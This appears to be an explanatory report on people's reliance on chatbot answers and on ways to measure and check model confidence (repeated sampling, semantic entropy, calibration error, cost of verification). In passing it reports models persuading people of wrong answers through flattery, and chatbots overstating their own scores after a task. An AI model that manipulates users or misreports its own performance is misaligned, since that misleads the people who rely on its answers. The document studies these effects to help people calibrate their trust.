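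When a reply opened with strong certainty, as in "I am confident that it is", people chose to rely on it 65% of the time on average. The rate was 55% in French, 62% in German, 66% in English and 79% in Japanese.

To estimate how often this would mislead people, the researchers also measured how often strongly worded answers were wrong. They gave three models 7,494 multiple-choice questions in each of five languages (the four above and Mandarin), with examples that prompted the models to express certainty or doubt. About 15% of GPT-4o's strongly worded answers were wrong, compared with 49% for Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta.

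The overreliance risk is the rate of reliance multiplied by this error rate. For GPT-4o in English, the reliance rate was 66.3% and the error rate was 11.3%, so the risk was about 7.5%. Averaged over the four languages in the reliance test, the risk was nearly 10% for GPT-4o and about 40% for Llama-3.1-8B.

These are estimates for each strongly worded answer, and nobody observed people being misled at these rates. The participants judged geography questions, while the models answered questions from MMLU. The multiplication also assumes that people would accept a wrong answer as readily as a right one, but someone who saw the whole answer might sometimes recognise the mistake.

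Language models don't usually use strong wording in their answers. Even after seeing ten examples that each expressed certainty or doubt, GPT-4o expressed one or the other in the required format in only 29% of its English replies. Rathi and colleagues cite earlier research in which people relied on plain statements even more than on emphatic ones. If that holds generally, removing phrases such as "I am sure" from replies would not make readers more careful.

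Hedges also have different effects in different languages. In Japanese, 59% of GPT-4o's expressions of confidence were weak, equivalent to "I think" or "maybe". But the bilingual participants were more willing to rely on a hedged reply in Japanese than in English, where such phrases are less routine, so the extra hedging protected them less than an English speaker might expect.

Both studies used models from 2024 or earlier, and neither seems to have been directly replicated with 2026 models. Current models make fewer errors on many tests, so the 10% and 40% estimates should not be applied to them. The 65% figure depends less on the model, since participants saw only a few opening words, though people's habits may have changed as chatbots became more familiar.

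### Length, fluency and references

The second experiment by Steyvers and colleagues also varied the length of the explanations. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median length of 115 words, and its short ones 34. A third version, of about nine words, gave only the answer and how sure the model was. Readers were most confident in answers with long explanations, less confident in those with short ones, and least confident in those with none.

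Longer explanations made readers more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Discrimination was 54% with long explanations and 57% with bare answers, which the researchers treat as no real difference. The longer explanations contained more reasons as well as more words, so the experiment can't separate the effect of length from that of apparent argument.

*Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar pattern among readers whose job was to assess the answers. ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Le Chat answered 23 questions over three rounds. Three evaluators judged each reply without knowing which chatbot had written it, and two analysts then looked for patterns in their judgements.

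The evaluators tended to treat long answers and many references as signs of quality, even when the material was irrelevant or the links were unreliable. In one case, Gemini used 1,551 words to explain bus passengers' rights and Le Chat used 386, but the extra length did not make Gemini's answer proportionately more useful.

The third round included questions about things that did not exist, such as one about changes in a UNESCO Charter on AI Education. Gemini correctly replied that there was no such charter, then listed changes anyway, drawing on other UNESCO documents. None of the evaluators reported this, although they knew the purpose of the study.

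Oliveira and colleagues conclude that people recognise fewer errors as answers become more plausible and fluent, but their evidence for this trend is weak. The evaluators and analysts were all members of the research team, six academics from one field and one institution. The questions and scoring forms changed between rounds, and the evaluators reported a heavy workload, so fatigue or harder questions could also explain missed errors. The main text includes no measure of plausibility to compare with the number of errors missed. The study is more useful for its examples of how informed readers make mistakes than for estimating how often they make them.

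### What people expect of computers and ranked lists

A calculator gives the same result every time, and it is almost always right. People who expect a chatbot to work the same way have no reason to ask it twice. This expectation is a plausible cause of misplaced trust, but the evidence for it is indirect.

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants discussed reasoning questions with a language model or with another person. They followed the model's advice 83% of the time and the human's 65%. Reliance on models was high even in the earliest conversations, before participants had a track record to judge by, and fell only when they saw evidence of mistakes. This is consistent with people expecting computers to be accurate. But the models may also have argued more persuasively than the humans, and the experiment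 did not measure whether people expected a model to repeat its answers.

Readers can also mistake a high rank for a high probability, for example in a list of possible diagnoses. The order shows only that the first item scored higher than the second. Suppose a model gives three diagnoses probabilities of 90%, 6% and 1% for one patient, and 12%, 11% and 10% for another. Without the numbers, the two lists look equally certain. If the model is well calibrated, the top diagnosis for the second patient has an 88% chance of being wrong, and the correct one is probably not on the list.

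In the multiple-choice experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, the model always chose the most likely of four letters, which for some questions had a probability below 40%. Busch-Geertsema and colleagues found that the first item on a list can also change from one attempt to the next.

Research on search engines suggests that readers give too much weight to the order of results. In a 2007 eye-tracking experiment, Bing Pan and colleagues rearranged Google's results and found that students strongly favoured links near the top, even when their summaries were less relevant. This is only indirect evidence about language models, whose lists often come with explanations and may contain no links to compare.

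### Whether training favours confident wording

Steyvers and colleagues suggest that post-training on people's preferences could make explanations too convincing, because people tend to prefer longer, more detailed ones. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly suggests that if users like a model to sound sure, training on their preferences may teach it to express more confidence. Neither paper tests its suggestion.

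There is somewhat more direct evidence that training with rewards can produce overconfidence. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) cites work by Xie and colleagues in which models trained to imitate examples tended towards calibrated confidence, while models trained to maximise a reward became overconfident. This result does not show that readers' taste for confident prose is to blame, because a reward can also come from a program that checks answers.

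Steyvers and colleagues also offer an explanation that doesn't depend on preferences. Once a model has written an answer, it tends to continue with text that supports it, as in the reply about the blue sky. The reasons it gives can therefore sound assertive even if the answer was only slightly more probable than the alternatives.

In line with this account, *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that models expressed more confidence in answers presented as their own than in answers presented as the user's, and were less well calibrated on their own. Post-training could have taught the models to stand by their replies, so the two explanations are compatible.

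One small comparison provides some evidence against the hypothesis that preference training causes undue persuasion. Cheng, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models*, found that people with medical training changed their answers in 19% of cases after reading analyses from a preference-trained version of a small model, compared with 31% for a version without that training. The difference may not be reliable, because there were fewer than 120 judgements per model on average, but it is a reason not to treat the hypothesis as established.

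### When people follow bad advice and reject good advice

Researchers studied automation bias long before chatbots. In 1999, the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published an experiment in which people performed a simulated flight task. Some had a computer that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended actions. The computer was highly reliable but sometimes failed.

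People with the computer missed events that their instruments showed but the computer did not point out. They also followed its wrong recommendations, which contradicted both their training and the instruments. People without the computer did better on the monitoring task. A chatbot user can likewise overlook a problem that the reply doesn't mention, or accept a false statement despite evidence against it.

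Ibrahim and colleagues stress that overreliance, which is a behavior, and trust, which is an attitude, do not always occur together. Someone who distrusts a chatbot may still copy its answer to save time. People are also more likely to accept an answer unchecked when a task demands more attention than they can give it, or when they have little inclination to think hard.

People sometimes make the opposite mistake and reject a machine's good advice, which researchers call algorithm aversion. In experiments from 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey let people choose between a human's forecasts and a statistical formula's. People who had seen the formula make forecasts were less willing to use it, even when it had outperformed the human in front of them. They lost confidence in the formula faster than in a person who made the same mistake.

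Research led by Jennifer Logg, published in 2019, found that people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from a person. This preference weakened when they had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. Professional forecasters relied on the algorithm less than lay people did, which made their forecasts less accurate.

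These findings conflict less than they seem to. People often trust a machine considerably at first, especially on subjects they know little about, and lose that trust when they see it fail. People who are confident in their own judgement, rightly or not, are more willing to reject its advice from the start.

The experiments by Jones and colleagues show how much readers' trust in a model depends on seeing it fail. Participants answered 30 two-option questions on science, logic and probability, which other students had got right only 47% of the time. They then discussed five of the questions with a language model, for up to five minutes each, and could change their answers. The researchers told the model which answer to defend. In the first four conversations, it always argued for the right answer with one group and always for the wrong answer with another. The fifth conversation tested how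 far participants would follow the model.

When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, the model with a good record persuaded them 67% of the time and the model with a bad record 21%. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, and the researchers conclude that the two models were equally persuasive. After four conversations with a model that was always wrong, people without feedback had not learned to discount it.

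Being right helped a model persuade participants only when they were already very confident in their own answers. Conversations persuaded people much more than a bare statement of the model's answer, and flattery was the tactic most closely associated with success. People who scored high on a questionnaire about enjoying effortful thought were best at resisting persuasion.

These percentages do not measure how often chatbots mislead people in ordinary use, since few chatbots are instructed to defend a wrong answer and few are wrong every time. An ordinary chatbot may be harder to judge, because its correct answers build trust in its false ones. Many users also never learn whether an answer was right, or learn only after acting on it. Advising people to trust chatbots less would not solve this, because those who cannot tell which answers are doubtful would reject good ones too.

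## How to measure how sure a model is

A reader cannot tell from a single reply whether the answer is doubtful. One way to find out is to ask the question several times, which takes a few minutes and works even if nobody knows the answer. If the model names a different date each time, at most one of those dates can be right. Another way is to use a number for the model's confidence, provided someone has checked how often the model is right when it gives that number. This check takes longer because it requires a set of questions with known answers.

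### Asking the same question again

The first step is to decide which differences between replies matter. If the question is what year a bridge opened, "1987" and "It opened in the summer of 1987" would normally count as the same answer, and "1986" as a different one.

The next step is to ask the model the question ten times in identical words, starting a new conversation each time. Within one conversation, the model is likely to repeat its earlier replies because they are part of the context. For the same reason, any memory feature that carries text over from other conversations should be switched off. The model and the search setting should stay the same throughout. Developers should also keep the temperature they normally use, because at temperature 0 the replies may all agree even when two answers were almost equally probable.

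Replies that mean the same thing form a group, and abstentions form a group of their own. The answer's stability is the largest group's share of all the replies. If seven replies give 1987, two give 1986 and one is "I don't know", stability is 70%.

Ten replies are a small sample, so the 70% is only an estimate. The Wilson interval, a standard formula for the uncertainty in a proportion, gives a plausible range:

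( *p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √( *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*² ) ) ÷ ( 1 + *z*²/*n* )

Here *p* is the observed share, *n* is the number of replies and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With *p* = 0.7 and *n* = 10, the centre is 64.4% and the margin is 24.8 points, so the interval runs from about 40% to 89%. If someone kept asking under the same conditions, 1987 might be the answer in fewer than half of the replies or in nearly 90% of them.

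Even if all ten replies match, the lower limit of the interval is only 72%. With 70 matching replies out of 100, the interval narrows to between 60% and 78%. Ten repeats are enough to tell a steady answer from a scattered one, but not to tell 70% stability from 85%. The interval is also slightly too favourable if the person chose the most common answer after seeing the replies, because the formula is meant for an answer chosen in advance. The interval estimates how often the model would give the answer, not how likely it is that the bridge opened in 1987.

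The next step is to repeat the test with the question reworded and report those results separately. Answers to identical requests vary because of decoding and the server, and rewording the question adds variation from the wording. The Wilson formula does not suit the two sets of results combined, because each wording may have its own distribution of answers.

Rewording a question can expose errors that repeating it misses. In their test of GPT-5 mini, Cicek and colleagues might have revealed the model's bias towards "true" by also asking about the opposite of each hypothesis, since a model that calls both a claim and its denial true must be wrong about one of them.

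### Semantic entropy

Sorting replies by hand is slow, and a computer that compares only their wording will treat replies that mean the same thing as different. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to automate the sorting.

"Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy" aims to detect what it calls confabulations, which are false answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random draw. When asked which protein the cancer drug sotorasib targets, a model sometimes correctly answered KRAS G12C and sometimes wrongly answered KRAS G12D, though the instructions were identical.

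The method has four steps. The model answers the question ten times at temperature 1. A language model then compares the answers and judges whether each implies the other, given the question, and the program puts answers that imply each other into one group. It adds up the probabilities of the answers in each group and rescales the totals so that they sum to 1. Finally, it calculates the entropy, a measure of how evenly the probability is spread over the groups:

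semantic entropy = −Σ *P*(*c*) ln *P*(*c*)

where *P*(*c*) is the probability of group *c*. If the service doesn't reveal token probabilities, the share of answers in each group can take their place, and Farquhar and colleagues found that this worked about as well.

For the bridge, the shares are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the semantic entropy is 0.80. It would be 0 if all ten replies agreed and 2.30 if all ten differed. Unlike stability, semantic entropy depends on how the remaining replies are divided. If seven replies give one year, stability is 70% whether the other three agree on another year or give three different years, but the entropy is 0.61 in the first case and 0.94 in the second.

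Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on 30 combinations of models and question sets, including trivia, biology and school mathematics. They measured discrimination, which is how well a score separates right answers from wrong ones. Semantic entropy reached 79%, compared with 69% for entropy calculated from the wording and 70% for asking the model to judge its own answer.

Longer texts need an extra step, because two biographies of one person may mention different facts without contradicting each other. The researchers tested GPT-4's biographies of 21 people. Their program split the text into 150 claims, wrote questions that each claim would answer, and had GPT-4 answer each question three more times. Claims were more likely to be false when the answers to their questions varied.

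Grouping replies can still go wrong. A model was asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, and it gave the full date in some replies and only the year in others. The program treated these as different answers and reported uncertainty where there was none. Someone sorting replies by hand also has to decide whether replies like these count as the same answer.

The models in that study date from 2023 and did not write out long chains of reasoning. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026) tested agreement in three openly available models that write out such chains, using 17 sets of questions, in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*. With eight answers per question, the share that agreed had a discrimination of 79% in mathematics, 76% in other sciences and 71% in the humanities. With only two answers, the figures were 71%, 67% and 63%. Repetition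 is still informative for reasoning models, but it takes more computation because each repeat includes a new chain of reasoning.

### When the model repeats its mistake

If a model has learned a common misconception, it may give the same false answer every time. Semantic entropy is then close to zero, as it would be for a well-known fact. Farquhar and colleagues state that their method does not address such errors. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls them self-consistent errors, and counts an error as one only if 15 randomly drawn answers all have the same meaning as the wrong greedy answer.

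Inconsistent answers therefore reveal a problem more reliably than consistent answers rule one out. When a model gives conflicting answers to a question with one right answer, at least one of them must be wrong, but it can also repeat the same wrong answer every time, as GPT-5 mini sometimes did with its verdicts.

Asking a different company's model may reveal an error that the original model keeps repeating, but models often fail on the same questions. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, gave six companies' models 41 questions about invented financial documents. Four or more models missed 47% of the questions that at least one model got wrong. A provisional correction of the marking reduced that share to 14%, so the size of the overlap is very uncertain. Errors were positively correlated under both markings, however, so agreement between two models is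 weaker evidence than it would be if their errors were independent.

### Where a confidence figure comes from

Researchers can measure a model's confidence from its token probabilities, from a percentage it states, or from its response when asked separately to judge its own answer. These figures may differ for the same answer.

Token probabilities take almost no extra computation, because the model calculates them anyway. Chatbot websites do not normally show them to users, but developers can sometimes get them through a provider's programming interface. In 2025, OpenAI and DeepSeek returned the 20 most probable tokens at each position for the models tested in *Certain but not Probable?* (Toney-Wails and Wails, 2025). *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* could not get them for OpenAI's reasoning model o3.

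These probabilities are easiest to interpret when the answer is a single token, such as a letter in a multiple-choice test. The total probability of a sentence shrinks as it gets longer, even if all the likely answers mean the same thing. Researchers often correct for this by averaging over the tokens. Farquhar and colleagues use this correction but say it has little theoretical justification.

Token probabilities are also harder to interpret when a model writes out its reasoning before answering. Suppose the reasoning goes back and forth between B and C, then concludes that the answer must be C. The model then gives the letter C a probability close to 1, because the context already contains that conclusion. This probability measures how well the letter fits the reasoning, and it is weak evidence that the reasoning is sound.

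Toney-Wails and Wails showed more directly that a token's probability need not match the probability of an event. They asked GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek to flip a coin and to roll a die, five times in plain words and five times with the word "fair" added. Both models answered heads and 4 every time. GPT-4.1's average probability of printing the token "4" was 96%, or 92% when the die was described as fair. Yet when the researchers asked it how likely a 4 had been, it correctly answered one in six.

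The easiest figure for an ordinary user to get is a stated percentage. The user adds a sentence to the question, such as "Give the probability that your answer is correct, from 0 to 100", and the model adds a few tokens to its reply. But the model produces this number in the same way as any other text, so the number can reflect which numbers people like to write.

In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) found that six models relied on a few round numbers when rating their confidence. Each model's three most common values made up 78% to 92% of its responses. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 100 on 68% of questions, and GPT-5.2 most often gave 95. A scale from 0 to 20 separated right answers from wrong ones slightly better than the usual 0 to 100. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) reports the same clustering in programming tasks, where right and wrong answers received the same few values.

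A model can be asked, in another request, whether its own answer is true. The probability it gives the token "true" is then taken as its confidence. Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic developed this method in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). Larger models judged their answers better, and models did better when shown several of their own answers before judging one.

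"Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know" also trained models to predict, before proposing an answer to a question, whether they would know it. The predictions partly carried over to new kinds of question but were poorly calibrated on them. This early paper is the main source for the claim that language models know what they know, but the "mostly" in its title is a necessary qualification.

An ordinary user can ask for such a judgement but sees only the verdict, not its probability. The verdict may also be less reliable if the user asks in the same conversation, given the finding that models are more confident in answers presented as their own.

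| Measure | Extra cost | Available to an ordinary user? |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between repeated answers | A full answer for each repeat | Yes |
| Token probabilities | Almost none | Usually not; some developers can get them |
| Stated percentage | A few tokens | Yes |
| Model's judgement of its own answer | One more request | The verdict, but usually not its probability |

### Checking confidence against results

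None of these figures means much until someone has compared it with how often the model is right. An evaluator first collects questions that have verifiable answers and resemble the ones the model will face in practice. The evaluator asks each question in a new conversation, records the answer and the confidence, and marks the answer without looking at the confidence. The evaluator then sorts the answers into bands by confidence and calculates the percentage correct in each band.

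Suppose a model gives 100 answers at 90% confidence, of which 72 are right, and 100 at 60%, of which 55 are right. The gaps are 18 points and 5 points. The expected calibration error, or ECE, is the calibration error that Steyvers and colleagues measured, with each band's gap weighted by its share of the answers:

ECE = Σ (*n*ᵦ/*N*) × |average confidence in band *b* − percentage right in band *b*|

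where *n*ᵦ is the number of answers in the band and *N* the number in total. Here it is 0.5 × 18 + 0.5 × 5 = 11.5 points. A perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of 0 on a large enough test.

The Wilson interval can show which gaps between a model's confidence and its accuracy are likely to be real. For 72 right answers out of 100, the interval runs from 63% to 80%, well below the model's 90% confidence. For 55 out of 100, it runs from 45% to 64%, which includes the model's 60% confidence, so this smaller gap could be due to chance.

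The ECE of 11.5 does not show whether the model's confidence was too high or too low, and it can change with the choice of bands, so it is better to report the bands as well. Users can also use the bands to adjust the model's stated confidence. As long as the model and the type of question stay the same, they can treat a stated 90% as roughly 72%.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains the best-known example of post-training worsening a model's calibration. On part of the MMLU multiple-choice test, GPT-4's ECE rose from 0.7 to 7.4 points. Confidence here means the model's probability for each answer letter, which post-training had altered.

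Kadavath and colleagues had found a similar effect in Anthropic's models, and a simple temperature change largely corrected it. This suggests that post-training had made the probabilities too extreme without destroying the information in them. The GPT-4 figures are now old, and they do not show how well the model's stated percentages matched its accuracy. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* compared token probabilities with stated percentages for GPT-4o and two Llama models. The token probabilities tended to be higher and were often slightly less well calibrated.

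### Why calibration is not enough

The model in the example got 127 of 200 questions right, or 63.5%. Suppose another model got the same number right and gave every answer a confidence of 63.5%. Its calibration would be perfect, with an ECE of 0, but its confidence would be useless for deciding which answers to doubt, so its discrimination would be 50%, the same as guessing.

The original model has worse calibration but better discrimination. Its discrimination is weak, at 59% with ties counted as half, but it gives the user some basis for choosing which answers to examine.

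A recent experiment shows how much the two properties can differ. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 unsolved problems in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, that it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of solving. They removed 13 that were already solved or badly stated. The model's estimates for the remaining 87 averaged 61.7%, and it solved nine, or 10.3%. The ECE was 51.3 points.

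Its estimates still helped to rank the problems, with a discrimination of 71%. The model solved 4 of the 17 problems to which it had given at least 75%, compared with 5 of the other 70. A mathematician could reasonably have started with the problems it rated highest and ignored the exact percentages.

The 51-point gap exaggerates how overconfident the model would be on an ordinary set of problems. The model selected problems for which its estimates were high, and such a selection will contain many overestimates. It also made these estimates before attempting the proofs, and predicting whether it will find a proof is harder than judging whether a finished answer is right. The discrimination figure is rough too, because there were only nine successes, some of them on closely related problems.

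### How people and models compare

People are often overconfident too, so researchers at Carnegie Mellon University compared them with chatbots. *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, Bittel's 2025 summary of the work for the university, describes how people and four chatbots answered trivia questions, predicted American football results and Academy Award winners, and identified hand-drawn sketches. Both groups estimated their scores beforehand and afterwards.

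People and chatbots both predicted higher scores than they got. Afterwards, people tended to lower their estimates, but the chatbots' estimates, if anything, rose. Gemini predicted it would identify about 10 of 20 sketches. It identified fewer than one on average, then estimated that it had got 14.4 right.

The Gemini result is an extreme case. The version of ChatGPT tested on the same task identified 12.5 sketches, about as many as people did, and Anthropic's Sonnet was generally less overconfident than the other chatbots. The researchers updated the models during two years of data collection, so the pattern was not confined to one version, but all of those versions are now old. They also deliberately chose tasks with uncertain answers. Danny Oppenheimer, one of the researchers, said the models would have answered a question like the population of London correctly and with suitable confidence.

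Asking a chatbot how well it did is therefore a poor substitute for marking its answers. Trent Cash, who led the study, still recommends asking a chatbot how confident it is on important questions, because a low figure is a good sign that the answer can't be trusted, although a high figure is much less informative.

### How well calibrated recent models are

Results published in 2026 range from fairly good calibration to very poor, depending on the model and the task. In July, *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reported the stated confidence of 15 models on 200 private multiple-choice questions. GPT-5, at its standard reasoning setting, had an ECE of 6.7 points, and Claude Opus 4.6 had 6.9. At the other end, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had 34.4. It was newer than several models that did much better, so a recent release date does not guarantee good calibration.

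Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most accurate of the models, with 83% of its answers right, but its ECE was 8.6 points, higher than that of some less accurate models. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question had an ECE of 5.3 points, though one person is too few to represent people in general.

ffrench-Constant and colleagues ranked the models mainly by the Brier score, the average of (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the stated probability and *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. An answer given at 90% confidence adds 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. The score rewards both calibration and discrimination, and a model gets its best expected score by reporting the probability that matches its real chance of being right. Five of the 15 models scored worse than a system that guessed at random and always stated 25%.

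A quarter of the questions were almost impossible for the models to answer except by guessing, such as one about the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. The stronger models usually gave their answers to these a 25% probability of being correct, which is right for a blind guess among four options, and were correct somewhat more often than that. Some models can therefore identify questions they have no means of answering, at least when they are instructed to give a probability. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's poor result came mostly from severe overconfidence on spatial puzzles and on exact recall of words from well-known texts.

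*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* tested 11 models released between 2024 and mid-2025. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time, but they were overconfident on hard tests and underconfident on easy ones. Psychologists have found the same pattern in people and call it the hard-easy effect.

To vary only the difficulty, the researchers asked the models to predict the age at which a person would die, given the person's sex and current age. The models also gave the probability that each prediction was right to within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. The researchers took the true probabilities from official American life tables. As the margin widened from 1 year to 20, average confidence rose from 34% to 81%, less than the true probability, which rose from 10% to 92%.

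A correction worked out on one set of questions may therefore fail on another. Someone who learns from easy questions that a model tends to be too cautious will trust it too much on hard ones.

Models that write out their reasoning did much better on the life-expectancy task, with an average ECE of 3.7 points against 15.0 for the others. But a model can work out the true probability in that task from public statistics, so the task does not test whether a model can tell that its own reasoning has gone wrong. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* cites several studies that found systematic overconfidence in models trained with rewards for checkable answers, which is how reasoning models are usually trained.

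There is little evidence on newer commercial models. In Sánchez's test, GPT-5.6 Sol stated at least 90% confidence in all 123 of its answers when it received only the relevant documents. Its average confidence was 98.5%, but 82.9% of the answers were right. Claude Fable 5 stated a wider range of confidence levels. When it stated at least 90%, its average confidence was 94.5%, and 94.8% of those answers were right. With irrelevant documents mixed in, GPT-5.6 Sol was about as overconfident as before, and Fable 5 became slightly overconfident.

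A single author at a company produced those figures from 41 questions, each asked three times. A later review found that automatic marking had rejected some correct answers because of their format, such as a date written in a different style, so the real gap for GPT-5.6 Sol may be smaller.

Dai and Wang report similar gaps for somewhat older models. When GPT-5.2 stated 95% confidence, it was right 85% of the time, and when Gemini 3.1 Pro stated 100%, it was right 79% of the time. Both models were about 80% accurate overall, which looks low for the well-known tests the study used. If some correct answers were marked wrong there too, the models were less overconfident than they appear here.

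Training can reduce the problem. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) reports that a model trained for calibration gave low confidence to most of its errors, and its reasoning did not become less accurate. It is unclear how widely companies use such training in their products.

Users can combine the two kinds of test. Del and colleagues asked each question more than once and requested a confidence percentage each time. They then took the most common answer and averaged the share of replies that gave it with the mean confidence stated in those replies. If two replies both give 1987, with confidence of 80% and 90%, the score is (1 + 0.85) ÷ 2, or 0.925. If the replies disagree, the method picks one at random. If that reply stated 80%, the score is (0.5 + 0.8) ÷ 2, or 0.65.

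With two replies, this score had a discrimination of 84% in mathematics, 80% in other sciences and 75% in the humanities. In each field it beat both agreement alone and stated confidence alone, even when those used eight replies. The weakest result was in law, at 65%. The three models were mid-sized and openly available, so the gain may differ for commercial chatbots. The score only ranks answers, so 0.925 does not mean a 92.5% chance that the bridge opened in 1987.

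## How to decide what to check and how to pass on doubt

Checking every statement a chatbot makes would take more time than most people have, and many of its mistakes do little harm. Whether a check is worth the effort depends on how likely the answer is to be wrong, how likely the check is to reveal the error, and how much harm the error would do if nobody caught it.

### When a check is worth its cost

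Let *p* be the chance that an answer is wrong, *d* the chance that the check catches the error if there is one, *L* the loss if the error stands, and *C* the cost of the check. Without a check, the expected loss is *p* × *L*. With a check, the user pays *C* and still suffers the loss in the cases that the check misses, so the expected cost is *C* + *p* × (1 − *d*) × *L*. Checking is therefore cheaper on average when

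*p* × *d* × *L* > *C*

Suppose an answer has a 5% chance of being wrong, and a $50 check would catch 90% of errors. If a wrong answer would cost $10,000, the check saves an expected 0.05 × 0.9 × $10,000 = $450, well above its price. If a wrong answer would cost $100, the expected saving is only $4.50, so the check isn't worth doing. The check breaks even when a wrong answer would cost about $1,111.

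The best way to estimate *p* is to test the model on similar questions with known answers. If it is right 72% of the time when it states 90% confidence, *p* for those answers is 28%, and the same check is worthwhile for any loss above $198. Someone without such a test can often still decide whether to check. With $10,000 at stake, the check is worthwhile whenever *p* is above 0.56%, which covers both a *p* of 2% and one of 10%.

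The formula can also help choose between checks. Suppose a quick check costs $5 and catches 40% of errors. With $10,000 at stake, the thorough check is better, because it saves a net $400 and the quick one saves a net $195. With $1,000 at stake, the quick check is better, because it costs $5 to save $20, while the thorough one costs $50 to save $45.

The formula leaves out the chance that a check will reject a correct answer, and the work of finding the right answer after a check finds an error. It also treats a loss of $10,000 as a hundred times as bad as a loss of $100, which is false for anyone whom the larger loss would ruin. People may reasonably refuse to put a price on an injury or a prison sentence, but they can still use the formula to decide what to check first. If two answers are equally likely to be wrong, the one that could do more harm should come first.

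Ibrahim and colleagues describe research suggesting that people deciding whether to rely on a machine already weigh how likely it is to be right, how likely they are to be right themselves, and what is at stake. But readers who judge the chance of error from the text alone tend to underestimate it.

### How small error rates add up

A report or legal brief contains many claims, and one error may be enough to discredit it. If a brief has 20 citations, each with a 98% chance of being right, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. To have a 95% chance that all 20 are right, each citation would need about a 99.7% chance of being right.

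Errors by one model may not be independent, because a single cause can produce several of them. In the extreme case, either all 20 citations are wrong or none is. The chance of any error is then only 2%, but when it happens the whole brief fails. The average number of wrong citations is 0.4 whether or not the errors are independent.

A company that uses 1,000 answers with 95% accuracy should expect about 50 wrong ones, but the accuracy figure doesn't show which they are. Checking all 1,000 at $50 each would cost $50,000 and catch about 45 errors, which is about $1,111 per error caught. If most of the errors would cost the company much less than that, it should check only the answers with low confidence or high stakes.

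Checking a random sample of answers gives an estimate of the error rate. If 5% of 1,000 answers are wrong, a random sample of 60 has less than a 5% chance of containing no errors. A sample of that size with no errors is therefore fairly good evidence that the rate is below 5%, but it leaves the other 940 answers unchecked.

### What counts as a check

A proper check compares the answer with a source that the model did not produce, such as the text of a court decision rather than the model's summary of it. The person checking needs enough knowledge to notice a mismatch, enough time to look for one and the authority to reject the answer. If any of these is missing, *d* may be close to zero, even if the organisation carefully records that someone approved the answer.

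*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) gives some idea of how different kinds of checking work in practice. Sixteen people each used ChatGPT in June 2024 to answer three factual or reasoning questions while thinking aloud. ChatGPT's first reply was wrong in 13 of the 48 cases, and participants submitted that wrong answer in 9 of them.

The participants then tried the questions again with suggested follow-up prompts, such as a request to explain why the answer might be wrong. They kept their original answer in 44 of 47 cases and corrected it in the other three. Their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in 8. Some said they had become more confident because ChatGPT kept giving the same answer.

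Reading sources seemed to help more. Across both rounds, participants submitted a right answer 11 times after ChatGPT had given a wrong one, and in 7 of those cases they had checked sources. One question asked how many grains of rice would be on the last square of a Go board if the number doubled on each square. ChatGPT assumed the wrong board size, and a participant who had accepted its answer discovered the mistake by reading a source. But in 4 of the 30 cases where participants checked sources, they still agreed with a wrong answer. The study was meant to find ideas for a larger experiment and was too small to give reliable rates.

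Asking the model again is a weaker check, but it can still be worthwhile. The SimpleQA test by Kalai and colleagues showed that comparing two answers from the same model can remove most of its errors, though it also discards some right answers. The remaining errors are those the model repeats, so a third query would probably catch a smaller share of them. For the same reason, a lawyer who has a chatbot review the same brief five times gets much less than five independent checks.

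Because models from different companies share many errors, their agreement shouldn't replace a source when the stakes are high. Disagreement is more useful, because a human checker can start where the answers differ.

A list of links only shows the reader where to start checking. In *I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), people answered medical questions with the help of an AI search engine that linked to its sources. Participants opened at least one link for about a third of the answers, yet for about two-thirds they said they had relied on their own reading of the linked sources. One participant said they assumed the AI's answer was right if a link's title agreed with it. HalluHard found that the most common error in models with web search was citing a real source that does not support the claim, which a reader cannot detect from the title alone.

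Links can still reduce overreliance. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* followed the ChatGPT study with a larger experiment, in which 308 participants relied less on wrong answers when the answers came with sources. Explanations made participants rely more on right and wrong answers alike, unless the explanations contained noticeable inconsistencies.

### When checking takes as long as the work

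Checking everything a model writes can cancel the time it saved. If a chatbot saves an hour of drafting and its draft takes 70 minutes to check, the user has lost 10 minutes. Whether this happens depends largely on the task. Opening a cited page is usually much faster than finding it, but checking that a summary of a 200-page report omits nothing important may require reading the whole report.

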